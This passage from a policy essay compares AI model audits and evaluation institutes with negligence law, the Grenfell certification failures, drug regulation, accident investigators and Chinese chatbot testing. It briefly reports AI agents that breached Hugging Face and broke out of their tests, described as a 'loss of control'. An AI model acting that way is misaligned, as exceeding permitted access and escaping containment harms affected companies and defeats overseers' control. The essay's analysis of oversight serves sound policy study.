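Apollo's terms give it some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Researchers also objected that OpenAI approves in advance which employees some assessors may talk to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces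 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

Other contracts give developers more control. In October Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before could choose their methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also described a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Trade secrets deserve some protection, but they may include evidence a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

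Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly examine particular systems. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine risks across the organisation. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could be sure that the company had not deceived them about anything important.

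These levels describe the strength of the evidence behind an audit, not the safety of the model. Suppose one developer gets a favourable AAL-1 report based largely on documents it selected, and another gets an AAL-2 report that identifies three faults. The second developer looks worse, but its buyers know more about the model. They would still need separate thresholds to decide whether the faults were acceptable.

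Auditors would also need oversight, and the paper proposes a non-profit body to provide it, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving to or from industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, the commercial company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. These organisations could all gain work from more auditing, but they also know better than most what auditors lack.

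An evaluation institute could supply the test methods for such a system, and it would be a better choice than the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum (2025) wrote that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results, which leaves the timing and depth to the company. The Illinois law that requires annual audits from 2028 will create demand for auditors, but developers will still write the promises that auditors check.

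### What a court makes of common practice

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. A gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, and other tugs that heard it took shelter. Neither the *Montrose* nor the *T.J. Hooper* had a working radio receiver, and no law required one.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against the tugs' owner because the tugs were unseaworthy without radios. He accepted that tug companies had no general custom of supplying them, but reliable sets had become cheap. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. Lawyers have since treated the decision as a leading case on negligence, the failure to take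 reasonable care.

American courts generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof, and they can treat a published voluntary standard in much the same way. A jury may count ignoring the standard against a company, or following it in the company's favor, but neither settles the case. This makes a weak standard less attractive to companies, since a court can decide that the whole industry was careless even if every company followed it.

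In another case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A party is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a developer could spend $200,000 on a test that would lower the chance of a $500 million accident from 0.3% to 0.1%. The test would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, so skipping it would be careless by this measure. Juries rarely have such exact figures, but if an institute has published a method and other companies use it, an injured person can show that the precaution existed, what it cost and what it would probably have found.

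The injured person must still prove that the missing test would have made a difference. A hospital hit by a cyberattack, for instance, may never learn which model the attacker used. Courts also act after the damage, although the prospect of a claim can change behaviour earlier. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" before selling shares to the public.

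The first large cases over runaway AI agents have begun. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian law against unauthorised computer access and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also sued OpenAI and called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Institute guidelines might help a court decide what OpenAI should have done to contain its agents. CAISSI and two other agencies issued ten practices on this problem in October, but these would be weak evidence of what a careful company should have known in the summer, because they appeared after the breach.

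### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a west London tower block, spread to the outside wall and up the building, killing 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in plastic-filled aluminium panels with combustible insulation behind them. The manufacturers had test reports or certificates for these products. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the products.

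Arconic made the panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or, as at Grenfell, fold them into trays called cassettes. The cassettes did far worse in fire tests. The inquiry found that Arconic had known this since 2005 and deliberately concealed the danger. Arconic did not give the bad results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier. The BBA's 2008 certificate led readers to believe that the panels met the fire classification for tall buildings, however builders fixed them. Arconic denies that it concealed information or misled any certifier.

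Celotex made most of the insulation. British fire laboratories could test a whole wall system by building a section several storeys high, lighting a fire at its base and measuring the temperatures above. Celotex's system failed this test in early 2014. For a second attempt in May, the company put fire-resistant boards in critical positions, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, left the boards out of its report. The inquiry found that BRE had been complicit. Celotex then used the test result to market the insulation for tall buildings.

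Another manufacturer, Kingspan, supplied a small part of the insulation. A pass in the large-scale test applies only to the exact wall tested, because a different panel or gap can change how fire spreads. Kingspan used a single pass from 2005 to sell its insulation for tall buildings in general, even after it changed the product and later tests went badly. The BBA and a body representing local building inspectors issued certificates that helped it do so. Architects, contractors and inspectors elsewhere could then rely on a short certificate instead of asking what kind of wall had passed.

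The inquiry blamed BRE, the BBA and UKAS as well as dishonest manufacturers. BRE staff had advised customers on how to meet the test criteria, and the organisation had put its customers and its standing in the industry ahead of rigour. The BBA had failed to reconcile its need to attract and keep paying customers with the independence that readers of its certificates expected. UKAS had accredited both bodies, but the inquiry found that its checks relied too heavily on their candour. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan for certifying AI testers would give UKAS the same accrediting role.

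Government secrecy also contributed. In 2001 BRE had tested a wall with similar polyethylene-filled panels for the British government, and the wall burned violently. The government did not tighten its rules, and it kept the result confidential, so tower owners who might have avoided the material never learned of it.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator whose duties would include testing and certifying products. The government agreed in 2025 to create the regulator but did not want it to issue certificates, because that would conflict with its role supervising certification.

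AI institutes share some of the conditions that made these failures possible. Auditors that developers hire share more.

| Condition before Grenfell | Auditors hired by AI developers | Evaluation institutes |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays the tester | Usually | No |
| The company can take its business or cooperation elsewhere | Yes | Yes, for closed models |
| The company chooses the sample and much of the evidence | Often | Yes, for unreleased models |
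| Bad results can stay private | Depends on the contract | Yes |
| Buyers rely on a short certificate | Not yet common | No, institutes issue none |

Because the UK institute is publicly funded, a developer cannot reduce its income by leaving, as a manufacturer could with the BBA. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the institute's need for access to closed models may still tempt it to accommodate developers.

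The UK institute also advises developers on fixing the models it tests, much as BRE advised manufacturers. As long as the institute sets no pass mark, this advice mostly makes models safer before release. If a law or purchasing rule made passing its tests a condition of sale, the same staff could end up judging whether a developer had followed their advice well enough. The institute could then use separate teams for advising and judging, or leave the pass/fail decision to another body.

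The British institute refuses to certify models, so it has so far avoided giving buyers a document like the BBA's. But a developer that advertises an institute's test can create much the same impression as a certificate would, even if the institute had the model for a few days or tested a different version. Public reports could prevent some of this by identifying the exact version tested, listing the safeguards switched on during each test and recording earlier failures. A buyer reading such a report on Celotex's wall would have learned about the boards and the failed first test.

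## What medicines regulation shows

In most countries a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective. Medicines regulation is therefore the usual model for compulsory testing of AI. But the United States and Britain both tried voluntary testing of drugs first. An American doctors' association judged drugs for half a century without any legal power, and many worthless ones stayed on sale. A British committee also had no legal power, but almost every drug company seems to have obeyed it during its seven years.

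### The doctors' seal

"Patent medicines", packaged remedies whose ingredients were usually secret, grew from 28% of the American drug market in 1880 to 72% in 1900, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. The American Medical Association (AMA) could not persuade the federal government to evaluate new medicines, and in 1905 it set up its own Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Products that the council accepted could carry a seal, and only those products could be advertised in the association's journal, *JAMA*.

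The journal's editor announced the council in a letter to other medical journals. Simmons (1905), in *Letter from Chicago*, described the council as technically an adviser on advertisements, but said it would judge products "whether offered for advertisement or not". The 15 members included Harvey Wiley, the federal government's chief food and drug chemist.

The council's secretary explained its ten rules in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (Puckner, 1919). A manufacturer had to disclose a product's exact composition and supply a method for checking it. The manufacturer could not exaggerate what the product did or, in most cases, advertise it to the public. If the council objected, the company could change the formula or its claims. If the company refused, the council published a report on the product's faults. Approval usually lasted three years. Like the crash-testers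 at IIHS, the council could also examine products that nobody had submitted, because they were on open sale.

The council was much better at finding out what a medicine contained than whether it worked. The AMA's laboratory could analyse the ingredients, but the council had no money for clinical studies, and the AMA did not let it demand them from companies. To judge whether a medicine worked, the council relied mainly on the opinions of eminent specialists.

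The council had enough influence to draw objections. A California medical journal told doctors to be suspicious of any remedy missing from the council's list, and *Look for the Union Label* (1907) called this a boycott. When the AMA asked other medical journals to refuse advertisements for unapproved remedies, *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) replied that independent journals should not comply. A company whose advertisements *JAMA* refused could therefore advertise elsewhere or send salesmen to doctors' offices. Puckner admitted that a critical report appeared only once, while the company's advertising continued until doctors had forgotten it. He also complained that some firms used the good reputation of their ordinary pills to sell a few other products with extravagant claims.

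Accounts differ on who paid for the council's work. Junod writes that it charged manufacturers a fee. But in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*, Morris Fishbein insisted in the 1930s that no manufacturer could pay "one cent" towards an examination, and that the money came from the AMA's publications. Fishbein edited *JAMA* and had reason to defend the council, but even on his account it depended indirectly on the industry, because drug companies advertised in those publications. After 1924 their advertising covered a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*.

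The AMA therefore lost an advertiser whenever its council refused a product. It ended the seal programme in 1955, and advertising in its journals boomed. FDA's *The History of Drug Regulation* nonetheless credits the scheme with controlling a substantial part of the American drug market for over half a century. The council could not stop the sale of products it barred from *JAMA*.

### What the laws of 1906 and 1938 could enforce

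The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not include the drug review that the AMA wanted. It did adopt the standards for drug identity, strength and purity in two private books, the US Pharmacopeia and its companion, the National Formulary. Doctors and pharmacists had published the Pharmacopeia since 1820. Federal officials could seize a drug that fell short of these standards, although a company could sell a different strength if the label plainly stated it. The Act also made companies list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, such as opium and alcohol, on the label. Many manufacturers stopped using some of these ingredients rather than list them.

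The Pharmacopeia offered no protection against a pure product that did nothing. In a 1911 case about a supposed cancer cure, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not ban false claims about a drug's effects. Congress banned them the next year, but only if the seller intended to defraud. In the 1930s officials seized Banbar, which was made from milk sugar and a plant called horsetail and sold as a diabetes cure. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. The maker presented letters from grateful customers. The government matched some of the letters with their writers' death certificates, which gave diabetes as the cause. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

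A law that cited NIST's guidelines on AI benchmarks would have much the same limit, because the guidelines don't set a result that a model must reach.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company sold the mixture without testing it on animals or people, and 105 people died, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), successor to Wiley's old bureau, needed its whole field force to recover the bottles. The FDA had legal grounds to act only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, but the company had been under no obligation to send the laboratory a sample before selling the product.

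The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object and could extend this to 180. If it did nothing, the company could sell the drug. The law required "adequate tests" but did not specify which tests were adequate. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, said that between 1938 and 1962 the agency had little good evidence of a drug's benefits to weigh against its risks.

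Better methods already existed. In 1944, in a report of the AMA's council, FDA scientists published advice on designing drug trials, with a note that it was "a pattern, and not a regulation". In 1948 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and colleagues published a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that assigned patients at random to receive the drug or not. Random assignment stopped doctors from giving the new drug mainly to their healthier patients, which would have made it look better than it was.

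Companies had little reason to go to such trouble. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group of patients who received something else for comparison. William Goodrich, then the FDA's chief lawyer, later described the evidence companies submitted as "a bunch of testimonials". A company's representative would give samples to a local doctor, who might write back that eight patients had taken the drug and done well.

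This is evidence against the idea that companies will adopt a test method because it is good. Researchers had published the method, the FDA had endorsed it, and the most respected voluntary body in American medicine had backed it. But companies still had reason to avoid it, because a controlled trial cost far more than a letter and could show that the product didn't work. A legal duty wasn't enough by itself either, since companies met the 1938 duty with poor evidence until the law specified something better.

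### The duty to show that a drug works

Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry from the late 1950s, at first mainly about prices. Experts told him that companies tested drugs badly and that few new products improved on old ones. In an interview the FDA published, a speaker recalled that both the industry and the American Medical Association opposed his bill for stronger controls.

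The politics changed after thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it because the evidence was too weak, so the 1938 duty kept it off the American market. But companies could still give doctors experimental drugs with few controls. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* estimates that nearly 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, and the agency identified 17 cases of birth defects.

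The Drug Amendments of October 1962 required "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked, from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Approval had been automatic, but now the FDA had to actively approve each drug. The amendments also extended the FDA's control to trials on patients, who generally had to give informed consent. Regulations later defined a well-controlled study. A company could compare its drug with a placebo, another treatment or past patients, but doctors' impressions no longer counted as evidence.

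Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. The agency gave the first stage of the review to the National Academy of Sciences, which assembled 180 specialists in 30 panels, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. Between 1966 and 1969, the panels examined about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses.

The panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for every use their makers claimed. This figure makes the results look worse than they were, because a drug had nearly five claimed uses on average and could fail on one while passing on the rest. The panels rated 40% of the claimed uses below "effective". Companies could then supply more data. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the drugs effective for at least one use, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*.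 About a third had failed on every use, and more than 1,000 products left the market.

"Ineffective" here meant that the company lacked substantial evidence that the drug worked, so some of these drugs may have been effective. The totals also don't show how many had carried the AMA's seal. But for years doctors had prescribed many products that no one could show did any good, and half a century of voluntary review had not prevented it.

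Companies fought the removals. Courts at first blocked the FDA from withdrawing Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn. The agency then announced that a company could not have a hearing unless it offered results from proper trials, and the courts accepted this rule. By the end of 1971 the FDA had turned down dozens of hearing requests, but the review of old drugs still took decades. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* still lists six proceedings without a final decision, and the products involved may stay on sale.

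The trials in new drug applications improved. Temple called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief", but said that companies began to state in advance what a trial would measure and how they would analyse the results. Some of this would probably have happened without the law, because American spending on medical and scientific research rose from $161 million in 1950 to over $2.5 billion in 1968, and statisticians were gaining influence in medicine. The law changed the behaviour of companies that would otherwise have chosen to sell drugs without good trials.

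### The Dunlop committee

Until 1964 a British manufacturer could sell a new drug without satisfying any independent body that it was safe. In 1963 the Labour politician Richard Crossman, quoted by Social Audit, said thalidomide had suddenly woken Parliament and the public up to this. A committee under Lord Cohen, a physician, recommended a voluntary scheme first and a legal one later, according to a speech in Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament. Hansard (1963) records that the health ministers accepted the plan in April 1963, with assurances that the drug industry and the medical profession would cooperate.

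The Committee on Safety of Drugs began work in January 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh physician. Its members were unpaid and had a small full-time staff. The industry's two trade associations promised that their member companies would not try a new drug on patients, or sell it, against the committee's advice.

A company first sent the committee its laboratory and animal results, and the committee advised whether they justified a trial on patients. The company later sent the trial results, and the committee advised whether the drug was ready for general use. The committee then collected doctors' reports of side effects. It read the companies' evidence and asked for more when that was inadequate, but did not test drugs itself.

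This let a small body handle a lot of work. Hansard (1972) gives 791 submissions for 1968, 848 for 1969 (about 16 a week) and 714 for 1970. More than 90% of the 1969 submissions were for new formulations or mixtures of established drugs, according to Hansard's *Drugs Committee on Safety*. The committee did not approve these automatically. Of the 768 products, it approved 633 and rejected 31. Companies withdrew 29, and another 75 got no further, generally because the evidence was still inadequate after the committee had asked for more. More than one in six therefore failed to win approval that year.

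Companies seem to have accepted the committee's refusals. In February 1965 Kenneth Robinson, the health minister, told MPs that the committee had no evidence that any of ten drugs it had recently rejected had gone on sale (Hansard, 1965). The Spectator's *Living with Drugs* said that manufacturers had kept their promise to submit new products and accept the committee's decisions.

In July 1965, Robinson disclosed that five drugs, each from a different company, appeared to have gone on sale without clearance (Hansard, 1965). He attributed all five to misunderstandings. The committee had since cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were no longer on the market. An uncleared drug was fairly easy to spot once pharmacies stocked it, but the committee might never have heard of an unauthorised trial on a few patients. The evidence that companies kept their promise is therefore stronger for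 sales than for trials.

Robinson had told MPs in February that the committee's decisions were confidential unless a company sold a drug without or against its advice. The five companies had apparently sold drugs without its advice, but in July he refused to name them because it would be "invidious". British ministers have been just as reluctant to say which AI developers refuse access. In the 1960s the secrecy did little visible damage, since companies obeyed anyway, but it prevented doctors from finding out what the committee thought of a drug it had rejected, or why.

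The Spectator (1970) attributed this obedience to the companies' knowledge that defying the committee would force the government to legislate. But Robinson had already told MPs that a bill would come when parliamentary time permitted (Hansard, 1966), so good behaviour could not prevent a law. It could still affect what kind of law the companies got, and Robinson promised to preserve the committee's flexible approach. The memory of thalidomide must have helped too, since no company wanted to be the one that had ignored the experts before the next disaster.

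### Why Parliament replaced a scheme that worked

When Robinson introduced the Medicines Bill in 1968, he praised the scheme it would replace. In Hansard's *Medicines Bill*, he cited the committee's report for 1965, which had found that, thanks to the manufacturers, the lack of legal powers did not hamper its work. The committee still wanted a law to make the arrangements permanent. Both the minister and the committee had an interest in calling the scheme a success, and neither estimated how much harm it had prevented. But they were arguing for legal powers over companies, so they had no obvious reason to play down any resistance from them.

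The Act also required the new licensing authority to consider efficacy and quality as well as safety, whereas Dunlop's committee had dealt with safety. A company needed a certificate before trying a drug on patients and a licence before selling it, and its advertising had to match the licence. In return, it gained rights that the voluntary scheme had not guaranteed by law. The authority could not refuse a licence on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy without consulting experts, and the company could put its case to them.

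Robinson said that a bill written four years earlier, without the committee's experience, would have been worse. The committee is the best example in medicines of a body without powers setting a standard that later became law. It worked out through practice what evidence a company should provide at each stage, and Parliament made a similar procedure compulsory once the industry had four years' experience of the committee's version.

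The Act took effect in 1971 and was much less strict with old products. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* explains that thousands stayed in use without further review. One was Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that campaigners blame for birth defects. In 1975, after a European directive, the government set up a committee to assess the old drugs, and the work lasted until 1990.

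### What the wait cost

A compulsory review delays good drugs along with bad ones. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and the regulator takes six months longer than it needs to. About 500 people die who could have lived, but their families will probably never know that the drug could have helped. The victims of a bad drug are much easier to identify, so a regulator that fears blame may be too slow.

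Before the 1962 law, a company could go ahead after a 60-day wait. Under the law it had to wait for a decision, which could take 180 days or longer. The controlled trials also took time. For the next two decades Americans argued over a "drug lag", the complaint that patients elsewhere got new medicines sooner. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, desperately ill patients demanded drugs that were still in trials. The FDA created ways to give some of them early access, and from 1992 it could approve certain drugs on indirect evidence, such as a change in a blood test, with further study afterwards. The argument about delay faded after Congress, also in 1992, made companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews.

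According to *Orphans in the Market*, critics of the American system often praised the British one for its flexible approach to efficacy and its emphasis on monitoring drugs after release. By the mid-1970s Britain had compulsory licensing too, so compulsion alone can't explain the difference between the two systems. The amount of evidence a regulator demands and the number of staff it has to review that evidence matter at least as much.

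Britain also had trouble with staffing. An official review in the Infected Blood Inquiry's *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987) found that the 1968 Act had "stood the test of time well", but that the licensing office was showing signs of overload. Treasury papers at the Margaret Thatcher Foundation include a complaint about the effect of delays on exports. The licence was compulsory in Britain, but it had become a voluntary standard for other governments, whose health ministries often accepted it as sufficient. A company waiting for a licence was therefore losing sales abroad too.

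### How far AI resembles medicines

Dunlop's committee is the closest parallel to the UK's AI institute. It was also a small British expert body that examined products before release and had no powers. The committee worked under more favourable conditions than the institute in most respects.

| Condition | Dunlop committee, 1964–1971 | UK AI institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Many, under a promise by two trade associations | A handful at the frontier, with separate agreements |
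| Where the companies answer to | Britain, for drugs sold there | Mostly the United States |
| Threat of a law | Ministers had promised one | No bill yet |
| Measure of harm | Injury to patients | Mainly what a model could help someone do |
| Fixed product | Yes, and new formulations came back for review | No, developers change models and safeguards often |
| Who has to supply the proof | The company | Largely the institute |

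Agreement should be easier to reach when only a few companies have to sign. But each company then has more bargaining power, because an institute can less easily do without any one of them. Trade associations could speak for most of the British drug industry, whereas no association speaks for both the American AI laboratories and the Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters.

Dunlop's committee needed papers, which a foreign drug company could post, but the UK institute needs access to a working model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models for a time. A British statute would have given Dunlop nearly everything he lacked, because the drugs were for sale in Britain. It would do less for the AI institute, because its most important tests concern models that may not yet be on sale anywhere.

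The threat of legislation has also been weaker for AI companies. Ministers told drug companies year after year that a law was coming, and it came. British governments have talked about AI legislation without producing it. An AI disaster on the scale of thalidomide might change this quickly, as thalidomide did in 1962. But drug laws tended to come after people had died, and an institute meant to prevent the first disaster can hardly wait until after one to get its authority.

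Harm is also harder to measure for AI than for medicines. A drug trial can count how many patients recover and how many fall ill. The same patients stand to benefit and bear the risk, so a regulator can weigh one against the other. Robinson gave MPs the example of a drug with serious side effects, which might still deserve a licence if it treated a worse disease. With AI, the harm often falls on strangers. A trial on willing users would not show how often this happens, because it depends on who else gets hold of the model and what they want to do with it.

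In Britain, manufacturers sent most changes to a drug's formula back to the committee. AI developers can alter a model's instructions, its safeguards or the tools it can use without releasing a new model. An institute that wanted to check every such change would face a workload something like the committee's 848 submissions a year. It could cope only as the committee did, by reading developers' evidence and running few tests itself. It would therefore need a test method that it trusted developers to follow.

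Drug regulators also learned to regulate drugs before they went on sale. The American thalidomide cases happened because the 1938 law controlled sales and largely ignored trials. An AI rule that applied only to public release would leave a similar gap, because it would miss restricted models and models that companies use internally. The 1962 law closed the gap for drugs by making companies show that a trial was reasonably safe to begin, and an equivalent for AI would have to start during development.

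The burden of proof is the one condition that AI developers could change immediately, without legislation. The American law of 1938 let a company sell its drug if the regulator did not respond. Dunlop's voluntary scheme in Britain was stricter on this point, because drug companies promised to hold a product back until the committee was satisfied. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have made such a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have told MPs that they would act on a serious warning or convincing evidence of danger from the UK institute, but this leaves the institute to find the danger, often in a few weeks.

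## What the power to compel would add, and what it might cost

A law could require developers to hand over their models and to supply the proof of safety themselves. Some public bodies already have part of this power. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model and start a process that ends in the model's withdrawal. American accident investigators can compel evidence but cannot order remedies. Chinese officials must approve a chatbot before the public can use it.

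### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement for high-risk systems, which did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

The Commission's AI Office normally starts by asking a developer for documents, such as records of how it tested a model. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this kind of evaluation by sending a formal alert. The office may ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or for deeper access, including to source code.

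If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Before that, it may hold talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's main duties, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

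These powers are weakest before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Developers that signed the code of practice send the office a report on each model at about the time they release it. The UK institute, which has no such powers, has often finished its tests by then. The office probably can't use its powers on a model that isn't offered to anyone in Europe, which was at first the case with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In early December 2026 the powers were only four months old, too new to show how the Commission would use them against an unwilling developer.

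### Investigators who can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. Its staff can enter a crash site, remove wreckage, and subpoena records and witnesses. The board publishes its view of the cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine a company, ground an aircraft or write a rule. The Department of Transportation must answer a recommendation within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses.

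Since 1967 the board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count the recipients acted acceptably on more than 80% of them. That is a very good record for an adviser. But the percentage counts a revised checklist the same as a new national signalling system, and the board has had much more trouble getting expensive recommendations adopted.

After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people, the National Transportation Safety Board began urging railways to adopt technology that would stop a train automatically if its driver missed a signal. Railways objected to the cost for decades. In 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress made the technology compulsory on many main lines a few weeks later, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. By the board's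 count, the technology could have prevented more than 150 accidents that killed more than 300 people.

A similar body for AI could demand the logs after an incident such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and publish an account without the company's approval. No institute can do this today. Developers would also need a duty to report incidents, because an investigator has to know that one has happened. And the Darien case suggests that when a remedy is expensive enough, a well-argued public report may not bring it about.

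### China's tests of public chatbots

China has required assessments of generative AI services since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

A national standards committee set out the test method and the threshold in a 2024 technical document, which later became a national standard. A company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. In a separate test, the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

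The standard is formally only a recommendation, but companies follow it because registration is compulsory and officials use the standard to decide whether to register a service. It also specifies what result is acceptable, which Western institutes have mostly declined to do.

China's procedure also shows what a government can do with the power to compel testing. Its first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing how models answered questions about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. A company can skip the procedure if it doesn't offer its model to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore satisfy the regulator about its chatbot without revealing much about whether the underlying model could help an attacker.

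### What British governments promised

In early 2024, before Labour came to power, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said the party would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one and require developers to release all their test data, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. In its first King's Speech, that July, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models.

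Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reported in March 2026 that ministers had been expected to have a draft bill ready at the end of 2024 and to begin a consultation the following autumn, but had done neither. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). That December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025).

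Clark's answer makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator can examine where doctors use it. It works badly for a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon, because that person will not seek a regulator's approval. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* noted in September 2026 that British laws that could apply to AI mostly do so once somebody deploys it, and put the responsibility on users rather than designers. No British regulator can test or block a system before release.

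Ministers have since become less definite. After several AI agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail* reported that he also said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. By late September, officials were threatening legislation to make developers open about new models, according to Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

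The government has nonetheless opposed the stronger measures before Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a last-resort power to order the emergency shutdown of an AI system. A government spokesperson answered that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)). Ministers also declined to support the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. The bill would ban AI systems able to override or evade human authorities in ways that seriously damage national security, and would monitor the resources needed to build them. Figueiredo (2026) wrote in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill was unlikely to become law but that the government had left room for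 narrower measures.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks and that developers should report incidents quickly. Both would probably need a law if companies resisted. But Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

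### The proposals of 2026

The fullest British proposal is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November. It lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute.

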